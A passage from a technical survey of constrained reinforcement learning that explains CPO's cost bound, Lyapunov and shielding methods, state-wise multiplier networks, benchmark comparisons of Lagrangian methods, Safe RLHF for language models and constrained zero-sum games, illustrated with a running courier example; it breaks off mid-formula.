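When a policy makes more than one decision, CPO's estimate of cost is only approximate, because a new policy visits different states. In the example of the courier whose fast road has a junction, the courier incurs a cost of 1 by choosing the fast branch at both the depot and the junction. The budget is 0.1, and the courier chooses the fast branch with probability 0.2 at each place, for an expected cost of 0.04. Suppose an update raises both probabilities to 0.35. CPO estimates that the change at the depot adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and the change at the junction adds the same amount. The estimated cost is therefore 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 =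 0.1, which is equal to the budget, but the true cost is 0.35² = 0.1225. The estimate uses the old policy's chance of reaching the junction, so it omits the combined effect of the two changes, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Halving both changes would cut this error to a quarter, which is why CPO limits the size of each update.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²,

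where ε_c is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. This is a bound on how far an update can exceed the budget, and it can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 ε_c. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_c is below about 0.07. Tangri and Calliess, who extend the bound to chance constraints, note that it keeps loosening as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Going from γ = 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 100, and δ would have to be 10,000 times smaller to make up for it.

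Achiam and colleagues also derive an update whose policies never exceed the budget, provided the first policy is feasible. It replaces the trust region with penalties that grow with the distance between the old and new policies. But when γ is close to 1, the penalties are so steep that the policy would barely change, so CPO keeps the trust region, which allows larger steps at some risk of exceeding the budget.

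The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further. For a neural network, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It then checks the proposed policy against estimates from a batch of episodes, and the bound does not cover errors in those estimates. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers cost, and the bound no longer applies. Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. With this margin, their simulated robots stayed close to the limit for most of training, although the limit still applied to the average over episodes.

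### Lyapunov functions

In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) start from a policy that is already feasible and improve it without leaving the budget. They borrow a tool from control theory, where engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove that a system is stable. In their version, a function L gives each state an allowance for the cost still to come. The allowance at the start can be at most d and the allowance at the end of the episode is zero. In every state, the baseline policy must satisfy

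c(s) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(s).

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state is also feasible. Applying the inequality at each successive state until the episode ends shows that the policy's expected total cost is at most L(s_0), and therefore at most d. This replaces the limit on the whole episode with a separate linear condition on the action probabilities in each state, so ordinary dynamic programming works again.

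The allowances have to leave room for improvement, so Chow and colleagues add a share of the baseline's unused budget to its expected cost from each state. If the baseline's expected cost is 2, the budget is 5 and an episode lasts 100 steps on average, dividing the unused 3 equally gives 0.03 per step. The algorithm finds the best policy within these allowances, makes it the new baseline and recalculates the allowances.

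Suppose the courier starts half of the mornings at the second depot, whose only road is safe, and the baseline is always to drive slowly. The baseline uses none of the budget of 0.5, so the courier can raise p to 0.5 at the original depot. The average cost over both depots is then 0.25, which leaves 0.25 of the budget unused. The next two updates raise p to 0.75 and then 0.875. With further updates, p approaches the optimal value of 1, and every policy along the way is within budget.

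With exact calculations, every update keeps the policy feasible and never worsens its performance. The method needs a feasible baseline to start from, and either a model of the environment or accurate estimates of future cost. The final policy may also be suboptimal. Chow and colleagues prove that the policies meeting the allowances include an optimal one only if the baseline is already close to optimal, which they acknowledge is hard to check.

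They also developed neural-network versions, which estimate the allowances from experience. In a simulated grid of obstacles, these versions started from random policies, and once they found a safe policy, all later ones were safe too. This result is experimental, because the proof doesn't cover estimation errors. The method limits expected cost, so the accident-prone robot's policy could still serve as a baseline.

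### Safety layers and shields

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm alone and checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) study physical systems in which some measured quantity, such as the temperature of a data centre, must stay below a limit at all times. Their safety layer predicts the next value of this quantity with a simple model,

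(next value) ≈ m(s) + g(s) · a,

where m(s) is the current value and g(s), the output of a small neural network, gives its sensitivity to the action. If the prediction exceeds the limit M, the layer replaces the action with the closest one that meets it:

a_safe = a − λg(s), where λ = max(0, (m(s) + g(s) · a − M) / (g(s) · g(s))).

Suppose a ball at position 0.85 must not pass 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves it by 0.1 in one step. The agent chooses a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and a corrected velocity of 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9. This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer calculates it for a single action instead of learning it over many episodes.

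In four simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, agents with the safety layer never violated a constraint. They also learned faster than agents without the layer, because violations kept ending those agents' episodes early. However, to get data for the sensitivity model, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, which ended at a time limit or at a violation. They suggest that in a real plant, a cautious backup controller would take over before a violation occurred.

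Wachi and colleagues list the method among those that guarantee safety during training, but the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the one-step model. The formula also assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time, and that a correction made one step before a predicted violation is early enough. A heavy vehicle moving fast towards a wall may have no safe action left by the time the model predicts a violation at the next step. To account for momentum, Dalal and colleagues started correcting a short distance before the real boundary.

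A shield can take longer-term consequences into account. The designer states the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, such as "never enter the loading bay until the door is open". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds the shield from such a rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield prevents actions that would break the rule. It works with any learning algorithm because it depends only on the learner's inputs and outputs. In every scenario tested, agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without one.

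A shield requires a model, available before learning begins, of at least approximately which actions are unsafe in which situations, and a mistake in that model undermines the guarantee. Chance events are also a problem, because in some states every action may carry a small risk, and a shield that tolerated no risk would leave the agent with no allowed actions. More recent research, including *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), therefore studies shields that guarantee safety with a given probability.

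### A multiplier for every state

The Lagrangian method can also enforce a limit in every state, but it needs more than one multiplier. Suppose the courier works from two depots, each with its own limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The fast road earns 7 more than the slow road from the first depot but only 2 more from the second, so the right multipliers are 7 and 2, respectively. With a single multiplier of 5, the courier always takes the fast road from the first depot and never from the second. If half of the mornings begin at each depot, the average cost is 0.5, but the expected cost from the first depot is twice its limit.

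With a limit at every state, the Lagrangian needs a multiplier function λ(s):

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + E[λ(s)(d − J_c(π, s))],

where J_c(π, s) is the expected cost from state s onwards and the expectation is over starting states. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so researchers use a neural network to represent λ(s). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such networks are hard to train.

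A multiplier network inherits the oscillations of a single multiplier, which lags behind the policy, and adds new ones. The usual method adjusts the network's parameters w by gradient ascent. If cost is over the limit at state s′, one step changes the multiplier at another state s by approximately

η (J_c(π, s′) − d) ∇λ(s) · ∇λ(s′),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to w. For nearby states this product is often large, so a violation next to an obstacle also raises the penalty on safe ground around it. The network can forget as well. Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, new data contain few visits to it, and updates for other states can erase the penalty that kept the agent away.

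Zhang and colleagues make two changes. They add a quadratic penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian for a single constraint, so that the policy reacts to a violation before the multiplier has caught up. If F(s) is the amount by which expected cost from s exceeds its limit, the policy faces a weight on cost of

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. They also stop using gradient ascent on the violation. Instead, they treat this weight as a target and train the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning. The network takes five small steps towards its targets after every 200 policy updates. If violations remain too large, the algorithm raises ρ by 1%, up to a maximum of 5.

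Going back to gradient ascent while keeping the quadratic penalty made training oscillate more, which suggests that the penalty alone does not solve the problem. The trained network's multipliers also seemed to reflect danger. They rose around each obstacle as a simulated robot moved faster and needed more room to brake.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge to an optimal function, and that any policy the algorithm settles on is feasible and optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent any function exactly, that the algorithm fully solves for the policy in each round, and that reward is concave and cost convex in the policy. The last assumption fails even for the courier with a junction, because the expected cost, pq, is not convex. Occupancy measures avoid this problem for a single budget, but Zhang and colleagues say that extending the argument to infinitely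 many state-wise constraints is difficult.

The experiments also use a looser limit than the theory. In the theory, the expected number of future violations must be zero from every starting state. That number can't be negative, so F(s) is never below zero and the update can never lower a multiplier. To avoid overcautious policies, the experiments allow a discounted expected cost of 0.1 from each state, so the multipliers can also fall. With the discount factor of 0.99, an agent can meet this limit with a 10% chance of an immediate violation, or with a violation that is certain to happen 230 steps later.

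## How well do the methods do in tests?

A benchmark for safe reinforcement learning is a set of simulated tasks that score an agent separately on reward and cost. In a typical task, a robot earns reward for driving to a goal and incurs a cost whenever it enters a hazard. Researchers set a cost budget, often an average of 25 per episode, and train each algorithm several times with different random seeds. Most papers then report the average return and average cost near the end of training. These two averages need to be read together because an algorithm can earn more reward by going over budget.

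### From Safety Gym to GUARD

Most of these benchmarks descend from Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues released in 2019. In its 18 environments, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. The layout changes at random every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route. Besides the reward and cost of the final policy, Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the cost rate, the average cost over all of training, because two algorithms can end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of accidents.

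Their main result was that Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) did worse than PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, even though, of the three, only CPO comes with a bound on how far each update can exceed the budget. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark, *Safety Gym*, notes that this overturned an earlier finding. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point to the approximations in CPO's updates, which sometimes produce bad policies.

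Safety-Gymnasium rebuilds Safety Gym on maintained software and adds new robots, camera-based tasks and speed-limit tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, the robot earns more reward by moving faster, but its cost also rises with speed. Ji and colleagues ran 16 algorithms across 54 environments.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) added drones and robot arms. Its safe algorithms were all built on TRPO with networks of the same size, so that differences in the results would come from the safety method. Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, but they struggled to earn reward with the arms.

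### How much depends on the multiplier?

Comparisons of whole algorithms don't show how much of a result is due to the multiplier. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) isolated its effect in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with 25 fixed multipliers and ten seeds per multiplier, for a total of 250 runs per task, each ten million steps long.

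The results depended heavily on the multiplier. A robot exceeded the cost limit of 25 when the multiplier was too low, and its return dropped when it was too high. Only values close to the best one gave a high return at an acceptable cost. Spoor and colleagues also found that return rose with cost in an almost straight line. The courier's trade-off is exactly straight, which is why the best road switches abruptly at a multiplier of 7. A nearly straight trade-off may partly explain why the robots were also so sensitive to the multiplier.

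These experiments left rewards in their original units, so some of the variation between tasks could have come from differences in reward scale. In 2026 Spoor and colleagues expanded the study to eight tasks and rescaled the gradients, a correction that Stooke and colleagues had proposed, but the best fixed multipliers still varied widely.

| Task | Cost limit 10 | Cost limit 25 | Cost limit 400 |
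|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper, speed limit | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker, speed limit | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant, speed limit | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

At a limit of 25, the best multiplier for Button is about six times the best one for Push, although the same robot performs both tasks. Tightening the limit to 10 raises the best multiplier by a third on Circle but triples it on Push. These increases agree in direction with the theory, because the best achievable reward is a concave function of the limit and rises most steeply when the limit is small, but a designer could not have guessed their size.

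### Learned multipliers against the best fixed ones

A learned multiplier removes the need to search for a fixed one. In the four-task experiments, it matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and achieved a higher return on Button and Push. In theory, no policy within the limit can beat the constrained optimum, so the fixed-multiplier runs probably did not reach it.

Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to how training unfolds. The learned multiplier starts near zero, so the robot first learns to earn reward while incurring a high safety cost, and then corrects its behaviour. With the best fixed multiplier, the robot is cautious from the start and improves more gradually. The method with the higher return on Button and Push is therefore less careful early in training, which is harmless in a simulator but might not be on a real robot.

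They also compared the standard multiplier update with PID control, leaving out the derivative term. The table gives each method's best return while under the limit, and the share of time steps over the limit after the agent first reached it.

| Task | Standard update, best return | Standard update, over limit | PID, best return | PID, over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 46.99 | 44.7% | 47.82 | 17.3% |
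| Goal | 18.76 | 47.3% | – | never reached it |
| Button | 5.23 | 24.4% | 4.17 | 26.6% |
| Push | 3.04 | 20.8% | 3.63 | 2.2% |

PID control cut violations sharply on Circle and Push, did slightly worse on Button, and never brought the cost down to the limit on Goal. The settings may explain that failure. Under the study's update formulas, an excess cost of 25 raises the multiplier by 0.875 per update with the standard rule, but raises PID control's integral term by only 0.0025. Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration, and they conclude that PID control moves the stability problem to the choice of constants instead of solving it. No update rule was consistently best in the eight-task version either.

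One suggestion is to deploy the best policy seen during training, since Lagrangian methods approach the cost limit only gradually. The designer would need to measure that policy's cost again on fresh episodes before relying on it, because the highest-scoring policy among many noisy measurements is likely to be one whose cost happened to come out low.

### A comparison of twelve methods

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared twelve algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, ten million training steps and five seeds. Their own method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, adds a correction to PPO-Lagrangian that acts only when cost is over budget. If g is the excess cost, the weight on cost becomes

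λ + α g / ‖∇g‖²,

where ∇g is the gradient of cost with respect to the policy's parameters, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the excess the correction tries to remove at once. Dividing by the squared gradient adjusts the correction to how sharply cost responds to the policy. If cost changes by 2 per unit of movement in the parameters, removing an excess of 0.4 takes a step of 0.2. If it changes by only 0.5 per unit, the same excess takes a step of 0.8. Without the division, the correction would be an ordinary quadratic penalty, much like the one in the augmented Lagrangian.

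The table shows the average return near the end of training, with the average cost in brackets. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID control | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,008 (15.5) |
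| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| Swimmer | 64 (30.5) | 67 (24.7) | 91 (4.8) |
| CarButton | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.70 (23.4) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on every task. PPO-Lagrangian and PID control each exceeded it on four tasks, in several cases by less than 1. CPO exceeded it on Hopper, PointGoal and both Car tasks.

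The gap was wider in the time each method took to recover from a violation. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 epochs on average to get back under the limit and CSPO took 3.1. On Hopper, they took 20.7 and 2.3. An epoch is 20,000 steps, so PPO-Lagrangian's average recovery on PointGoal took more than 140,000 steps.

CSPO's lead is less clear than it looks in the table. On HalfCheetah, a primal-dual method called FOCOPS had a return of 2,871, 43% higher than CSPO's, at a cost of 20.3. On Swimmer, the uncertainty in CSPO's return is more than half the return. An augmented Lagrangian method recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah, and on PointButton CSPO had more violations than PPO-Lagrangian, 104 against 83. Belouadah and colleagues also set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion, while each competing method used one group of settings throughout. A rule that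 chooses α automatically controlled costs about as well as the tuned values but didn't consistently produce higher returns.

PID control's results on the navigation tasks are hard to reconcile with those of Stooke and colleagues, who reported the best performance on Safety Gym at the time and less sensitivity to settings. On PointGoal it earned less than a third of PPO-Lagrangian's return here, whereas in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues the cost never came down to the limit. The two sets of constants apparently made the robot too cautious in the first case and not cautious enough in the second. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. PID control can clearly help, but the gain depends more on tuning than the original tests suggested.

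*Saute RL* also reports how costs were distributed, which most comparisons leave out. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal, PID control had an average cost of 13.7 during training, but one episode in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more. The paper's own method, which includes the remaining budget in the state, had an average cost of 0.22 and a task score close to PID control's. At least 99% of its episodes had zero cost, so the rest must have averaged about 22 or more.

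### Learning rates and biased cost estimates

Spoor and colleagues used a software library called OmniSafe, as did Belouadah and colleagues. Its documentation, *Lagrangian Methods*, warns that a high initial multiplier or learning rate may lower the reward, and that a low one may lead to constraint violations.

Belouadah and colleagues tested four values each for the initial multiplier and the learning rate. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high initial multiplier often left the policy too cautious, while a low one could lead to long violations or swings in cost. The learning rate also affected the size of these swings. CSPO reached similar final results with initial multipliers from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it left part of the budget unused. CSPO is less sensitive because its correction reacts to a violation immediately, so it depends less on how fast the multiplier changes.

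Researchers are still working on the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the ratio between the policy's step size and the multiplier's as a source of trouble in standard primal-dual training. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace PID control with a more elaborate controller meant to cancel disturbances. They report 74% fewer violations in the best case.

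Errors in the learned cost estimates are another weakness, though there is less evidence for it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that SAC-Lagrangian has biased value estimates, like other off-policy methods, which learn partly from data that earlier policies collected. Suppose the courier's critic puts the cost of the fast road at 0.8 instead of 1. If the multiplier update uses this estimate, training settles where 0.8p = 0.5, so the courier takes the fast road 62.5% of the time and exceeds the budget by a quarter. If the update uses measured costs instead, the multiplier rises from 7 to 8.75 and offsets the error. Using measured costs works for a single decision, but one multiplier can't correct a critic that underestimates cost in some states and overestimates it in others.

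Spoor and colleagues ran a small test of SAC-Lagrangian on Circle with five seeds, and it achieved a worse trade-off between return and cost than PPO-Lagrangian. This is consistent with a biased critic, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

### Safe RLHF

Language models are now one of the main applications of the Lagrangian method outside robotics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score well. A single score works poorly when the most helpful answer would also be harmful. Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that techniques for learning rewards from human data could also learn costs.

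Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, does so. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, it collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The first set trains a reward model r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x, and the other trains a cost model c(x, y). The language model π then has to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

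where D measures how far π has moved from the model it started as, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for moving. PPO updates the language model while the multiplier adjusts to the measured cost. The method is therefore PPO-Lagrangian with a prompt as the state and a whole response as the action. Dai and colleagues applied it to Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and human evaluators judged the result both more helpful and less harmful than the original.

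Like any expected-cost budget, the constraint allows a few very harmful responses among many harmless ones. Safe RLHF also offers no guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the limit at all, and several successors try to supply stronger assurances:

- HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, requires the trained model to meet its safety constraint with high probability.
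- RAD, from 2026, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

Other papers aim for simpler training. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which learned multipliers were meant to replace. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates a response. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* keeps the learned multiplier but changes the updates, because developers deploy the final model, not an average over training.

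All of these methods depend on the quality of the cost model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 70-million-parameter language model using the seven-billion-parameter reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. If such a cost model fails to detect some kind of harm, the multiplier doesn't react to it, and an evaluation that uses the same cost model misses it too. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a more general objection, that the problem of specifying what people want may only move from the reward function to the cost function. They reply that a rule such as not striking a human applies to almost any task, so a learned cost should transfer better than a learned reward. The benchmark results above don't test that conjecture, because the simulator supplies the correct cost at every step.

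### What a fixed environment leaves out

Safety Gym draws its layouts at random from a distribution that doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If a robot fails in one layout out of 10,000, and each failure has a cost of 1,000, the failures add only 0.1 to its average cost. An opponent who could choose the layout would pick that one every time, and the average would be 1,000.

Some benchmark tasks contain moving obstacles or other agents. Safety-Gymnasium has objects called gremlins that move around the robot. GUARD includes chase and defence tasks but models its tasks as CMDPs with one decision-maker. In Safety-Gymnasium's multi-agent tasks, several learners share one reward. In Safety-Gymnasium's formal model, each agent's cost depends on the state and that agent's own action, so no agent gains by making another exceed its cost budget.

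A low cost in these tests therefore shows that a multiplier suits the agent's training environment. If an opponent changes the transitions or costs during play, a multiplier that adjusts over hundreds of thousands of steps may adapt slowly.

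## When do multipliers still work in a game between two opponents?

A zero-sum Markov game is a Markov decision process with a second player. In each state s, the agent picks an action a while an opponent picks an action b. The agent then receives reward r(s, a, b), the opponent receives −r(s, a, b), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b). The model comes from Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953). In a retrospective of the same name, Solan and Vieille (2015) describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game.

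Shapley proved that such a game has a stationary equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by departing from a rule that depends only on the current state. The value V(s) of the game from each state satisfies

V(s) = val [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ],

where val is the minimax value of the table with the agent's actions as rows and the opponent's as columns. To find V, start with any guess, solve the table for every state, and use the results as the next guess. If a guess is wrong by at most ε in every state, the table entries are wrong by at most γε, and so is the value of each table. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the error to less than a tenth.

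A budget breaks this state-by-state method, as it does for a single agent. The minimax theorem then has to apply to whole policies, and it requires that neither player's choice changes the set of policies open to the other. A limit on each player's own behaviour meets that requirement, while a limit on their combined behaviour does not. (A budget can also bind only the agent even though the opponent affects its cost.)

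### Limits on each player's own behaviour

Suppose a rival wants to reduce the courier's pay and can delay traffic on one of the two roads each day. The rival gains whatever the courier loses.

| Courier's pay | Rival delays the fast road | Rival delays the slow road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 6 | 10 |
| Slow road | 3 | 1 |

The courier may still take the fast road at most half the time, so p ≤ 0.5. The rival has a permit to delay the fast road on at most 40% of days, so q ≤ 0.4, where q is the probability of doing so. The courier's expected pay is

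1 + 9p + 2q − 6pq.

The fast road pays more than the slow road whatever the rival does, so the courier sets p to 0.5. Expected pay is then 5.5 − q, and the rival sets q to 0.4. The courier earns 5.1, whichever of them commits first.

Each player has a multiplier. At q = 0.4, expected pay rises by 6.6 per unit of p, so the courier's multiplier λ is 6.6. At p = 0.5, expected pay falls by 1 per unit of q, so the rival's multiplier μ is 1. Adding both penalties to the courier's pay gives

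1 + 9p + 2q − 6pq + λ(0.5 − p) + μ(q − 0.4).

This is still a zero-sum game, so the courier's penalty is a gain for the rival. But the rival has no influence over p, so gaining λ(p − 0.5) doesn't change which road it prefers to delay. Likewise, the rival's penalty is a gain for the courier but doesn't change which road the courier prefers. At these multipliers, (0.5, 0.4) is the only pair of strategies that leaves both players indifferent between roads.

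Linear programming solves larger games of this kind. Let x and y be the mixed strategies of the agent and the opponent, with payoff xᵀAy. The agent must satisfy Gx ≤ g and the opponent Hy ≥ h, where these inequalities include the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. For a given x, the opponent's best response solves

minimise (Aᵀx)ᵀy over y ≥ 0, subject to Hy ≥ h.

By linear programming duality, this minimum equals the maximum of hᵀw over prices w ≥ 0 that satisfy Hᵀw ≤ Aᵀx. The agent can therefore choose x and w together:

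maximise hᵀw over x ≥ 0 and w ≥ 0, subject to Hᵀw ≤ Aᵀx and Gx ≤ g.

The program is linear because H and h don't depend on x. The opponent's multiplier is the weight on the opponent's budget constraint, and solving the dual gives the opponent's strategy and the agent's multiplier.

The limits don't have to be linear, as long as each player's set of permitted strategies is convex and closed. Madani, Lisser and Toffano (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Complex Zero-Sum Games*, study players who must each meet their own limits with a given probability, sometimes without knowing the exact distribution of the uncertainty. They rewrite these requirements as convex constraints and prove that a saddle point still exists. One of their examples is a transmitter facing a jammer.

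### Separate state processes

In a Markov game, occupancy measures can take the place of x and y, provided that each player has a state of its own. Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2005), in *Zero-sum constrained stochastic games with independent state processes*, study two players whose transitions and constraints depend only on their own states and actions. Only the payoff connects them. Once both states have settled into their long-run frequencies, the chance of finding the agent at (s₁, a) and the opponent at (s₂, b) is the product of the two occupancy measures, so the average payoff is

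Σ ν₁(s₁, a) ν₂(s₂, b) r(s₁, a, s₂, b).

This is bilinear, meaning linear in each of ν₁ and ν₂ when the other is fixed. The flow constraints and budgets for ν₁ don't involve ν₂, so a linear program gives the value of the game and a saddle-point policy for each player. Altman and colleagues apply this approach to a wireless network in which each player has its own power limit.

Multipliers work here mainly because the two players' states are separate. If the rival's delays helped decide which junction the courier reached next, the courier's flow constraints would contain the rival's action probabilities. Whether the courier stayed within a limit on near misses would then depend on the rival too, even if the chance of a near miss at each junction depended only on how the courier drove there.

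The product formula also requires long-run averages or a separate occupancy measure for each time step. It can fail for a discounted total, because two drivers could each spend half of their discounted time in the same tunnel, one early and the other late, and never meet.

A shared state is easier to handle when only one player controls its transitions. Several researchers have reduced such games to linear programs, at first with constraints only on the controlling player. *Constrained Markov games with transition probabilities controlled by a single player* adds constraints of a special type, called subscription constraints, on the other player. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, explain that a subscription cost depends on how a player plans to act in each state, not on how often that state occurs. An annual fee for the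 right to use a toll bridge is one example. A toll for each crossing would not work, because a player who doesn't control the transitions can't control how often it reaches the bridge.

If both players influence the state, a solution may still exist but be harder to use. *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints* proves that a zero-sum game with average-cost limits on one player has a value under certain recurrence conditions, but the optimal strategies it constructs are not stationary.

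These linear programs also require the players' interests to be exactly opposed. Singh and Hemachandra look for equilibria by writing each player's best response as a linear program and adding the two duality gaps. The sum is never negative and is zero exactly at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the payoff terms xᵀAy and −xᵀAy cancel, which leaves a linear objective. If the second player's payoff is xᵀBy instead, the term xᵀ(A + B)y remains and the problem becomes a non-convex quadratic program, which is much harder to solve. Singh and Hemachandra get such a program even when each player's limits depend only on that player's own behaviour.

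### When both players draw on one budget

Now suppose the courier and the rival share a loading bay that is open for one hour a day. The rival uses it for a fraction x of the hour and the courier for a fraction y, and the rival pays the courier y − x. The rival wants to minimise this payment and the courier wants to maximise it.

If each of them could use the bay for up to an hour regardless of the other, both would choose the full hour and the payment would be 0. But the bay holds one vehicle, so x + y ≤ 1. If the rival commits first, the rival takes the whole hour, the courier gets nothing, and the payment is −1. If the courier commits first, the payment is 1:

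min over x of max over y ≤ 1 − x of (y − x) = −1,

max over y of min over x ≤ 1 − y of (y − x) = 1.

In an ordinary zero-sum game, committing first never helps, because the other player can respond to the commitment. This is the max-min inequality,

max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

Without a shared constraint, the max-min value is at most the min-max value, because for any x₀ and y₀, the minimum of f(x, y₀) over x is at most f(x₀, y₀), which is at most the maximum of f(x₀, y) over y. A shared constraint may forbid the pair (x₀, y₀), and then the proof cannot use f(x₀, y₀) to link the two values. In the loading-bay game, for example, the best first moves are x₀ = 1 and y₀ = 1, which are forbidden as a pair because together they need two hours. Tsaknakis, Hong and Zhang (2021), in *Minimax Problems with Coupled Linear Constraints*, prove that with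 linear shared constraints the value when the minimiser commits first can be below, equal to or above the value when the maximiser does.

Even when the players choose simultaneously, different equilibria can have different payoffs. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to another choice that the constraints allow, given the others' choices. In the loading-bay game, any split that uses the full hour is such an equilibrium, because neither player can take more time without breaking the limit. The payment can therefore be anything from −1 to 1. In an ordinary zero-sum game, every equilibrium has the same payoff, which is why one can speak of the value of the game.

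Tsaknakis and colleagues give examples in which one player attacks the other by using up a shared limit. An adversary can inject traffic into a network to fill the low-cost links, forcing the regular user to send data along higher-cost ones. A radio jammer can use up part of a channel's cap on total transmission power, which interferes with the user's signal and leaves the user less power to transmit.

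### Who pays the penalty?

The usual Lagrangian would subtract λ(x + y − 1) from the courier's payoff. Because the game is zero-sum, this adds the same amount to the rival's payoff. The rival therefore gains from overusing the bay, and gains more as λ grows. Reversing the sign penalises the rival for overuse but rewards the courier for it.

| Courier's payoff | Choices when λ is above 1 | Payment y − x |
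|---|---|---|
| y − x − λ(x + y − 1) | Rival takes the full hour, courier takes none | −1 |
| y − x + λ(x + y − 1) | Courier takes the full hour, rival takes none | 1 |

In both versions, the players stay within the hour, but the sign of the penalty determines who wins. When λ is below 1, however, both players choose the full hour in either version and exceed the limit.

Splitting the penalty requires an assumption about how much each player cares whether the others meet their constraints. *Constrained Games* (2009) argues that each player's own payoff and constraints are not enough to define an equilibrium without this assumption. The paper studies three versions of it and finds that they lead to completely different equilibrium behaviour.

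Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the players compete for reward but share responsibility for the constraint. Each player has its own states and transitions, and the expected costs of the two players, J₁ and J₂, must satisfy J₁ + J₂ ≤ b. Their generalised Lagrangian charges both players for a violation. Leaving out terms that cancel or that neither player's current choice affects, the payoff becomes

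(expected reward) + λJ₁ − λJ₂,

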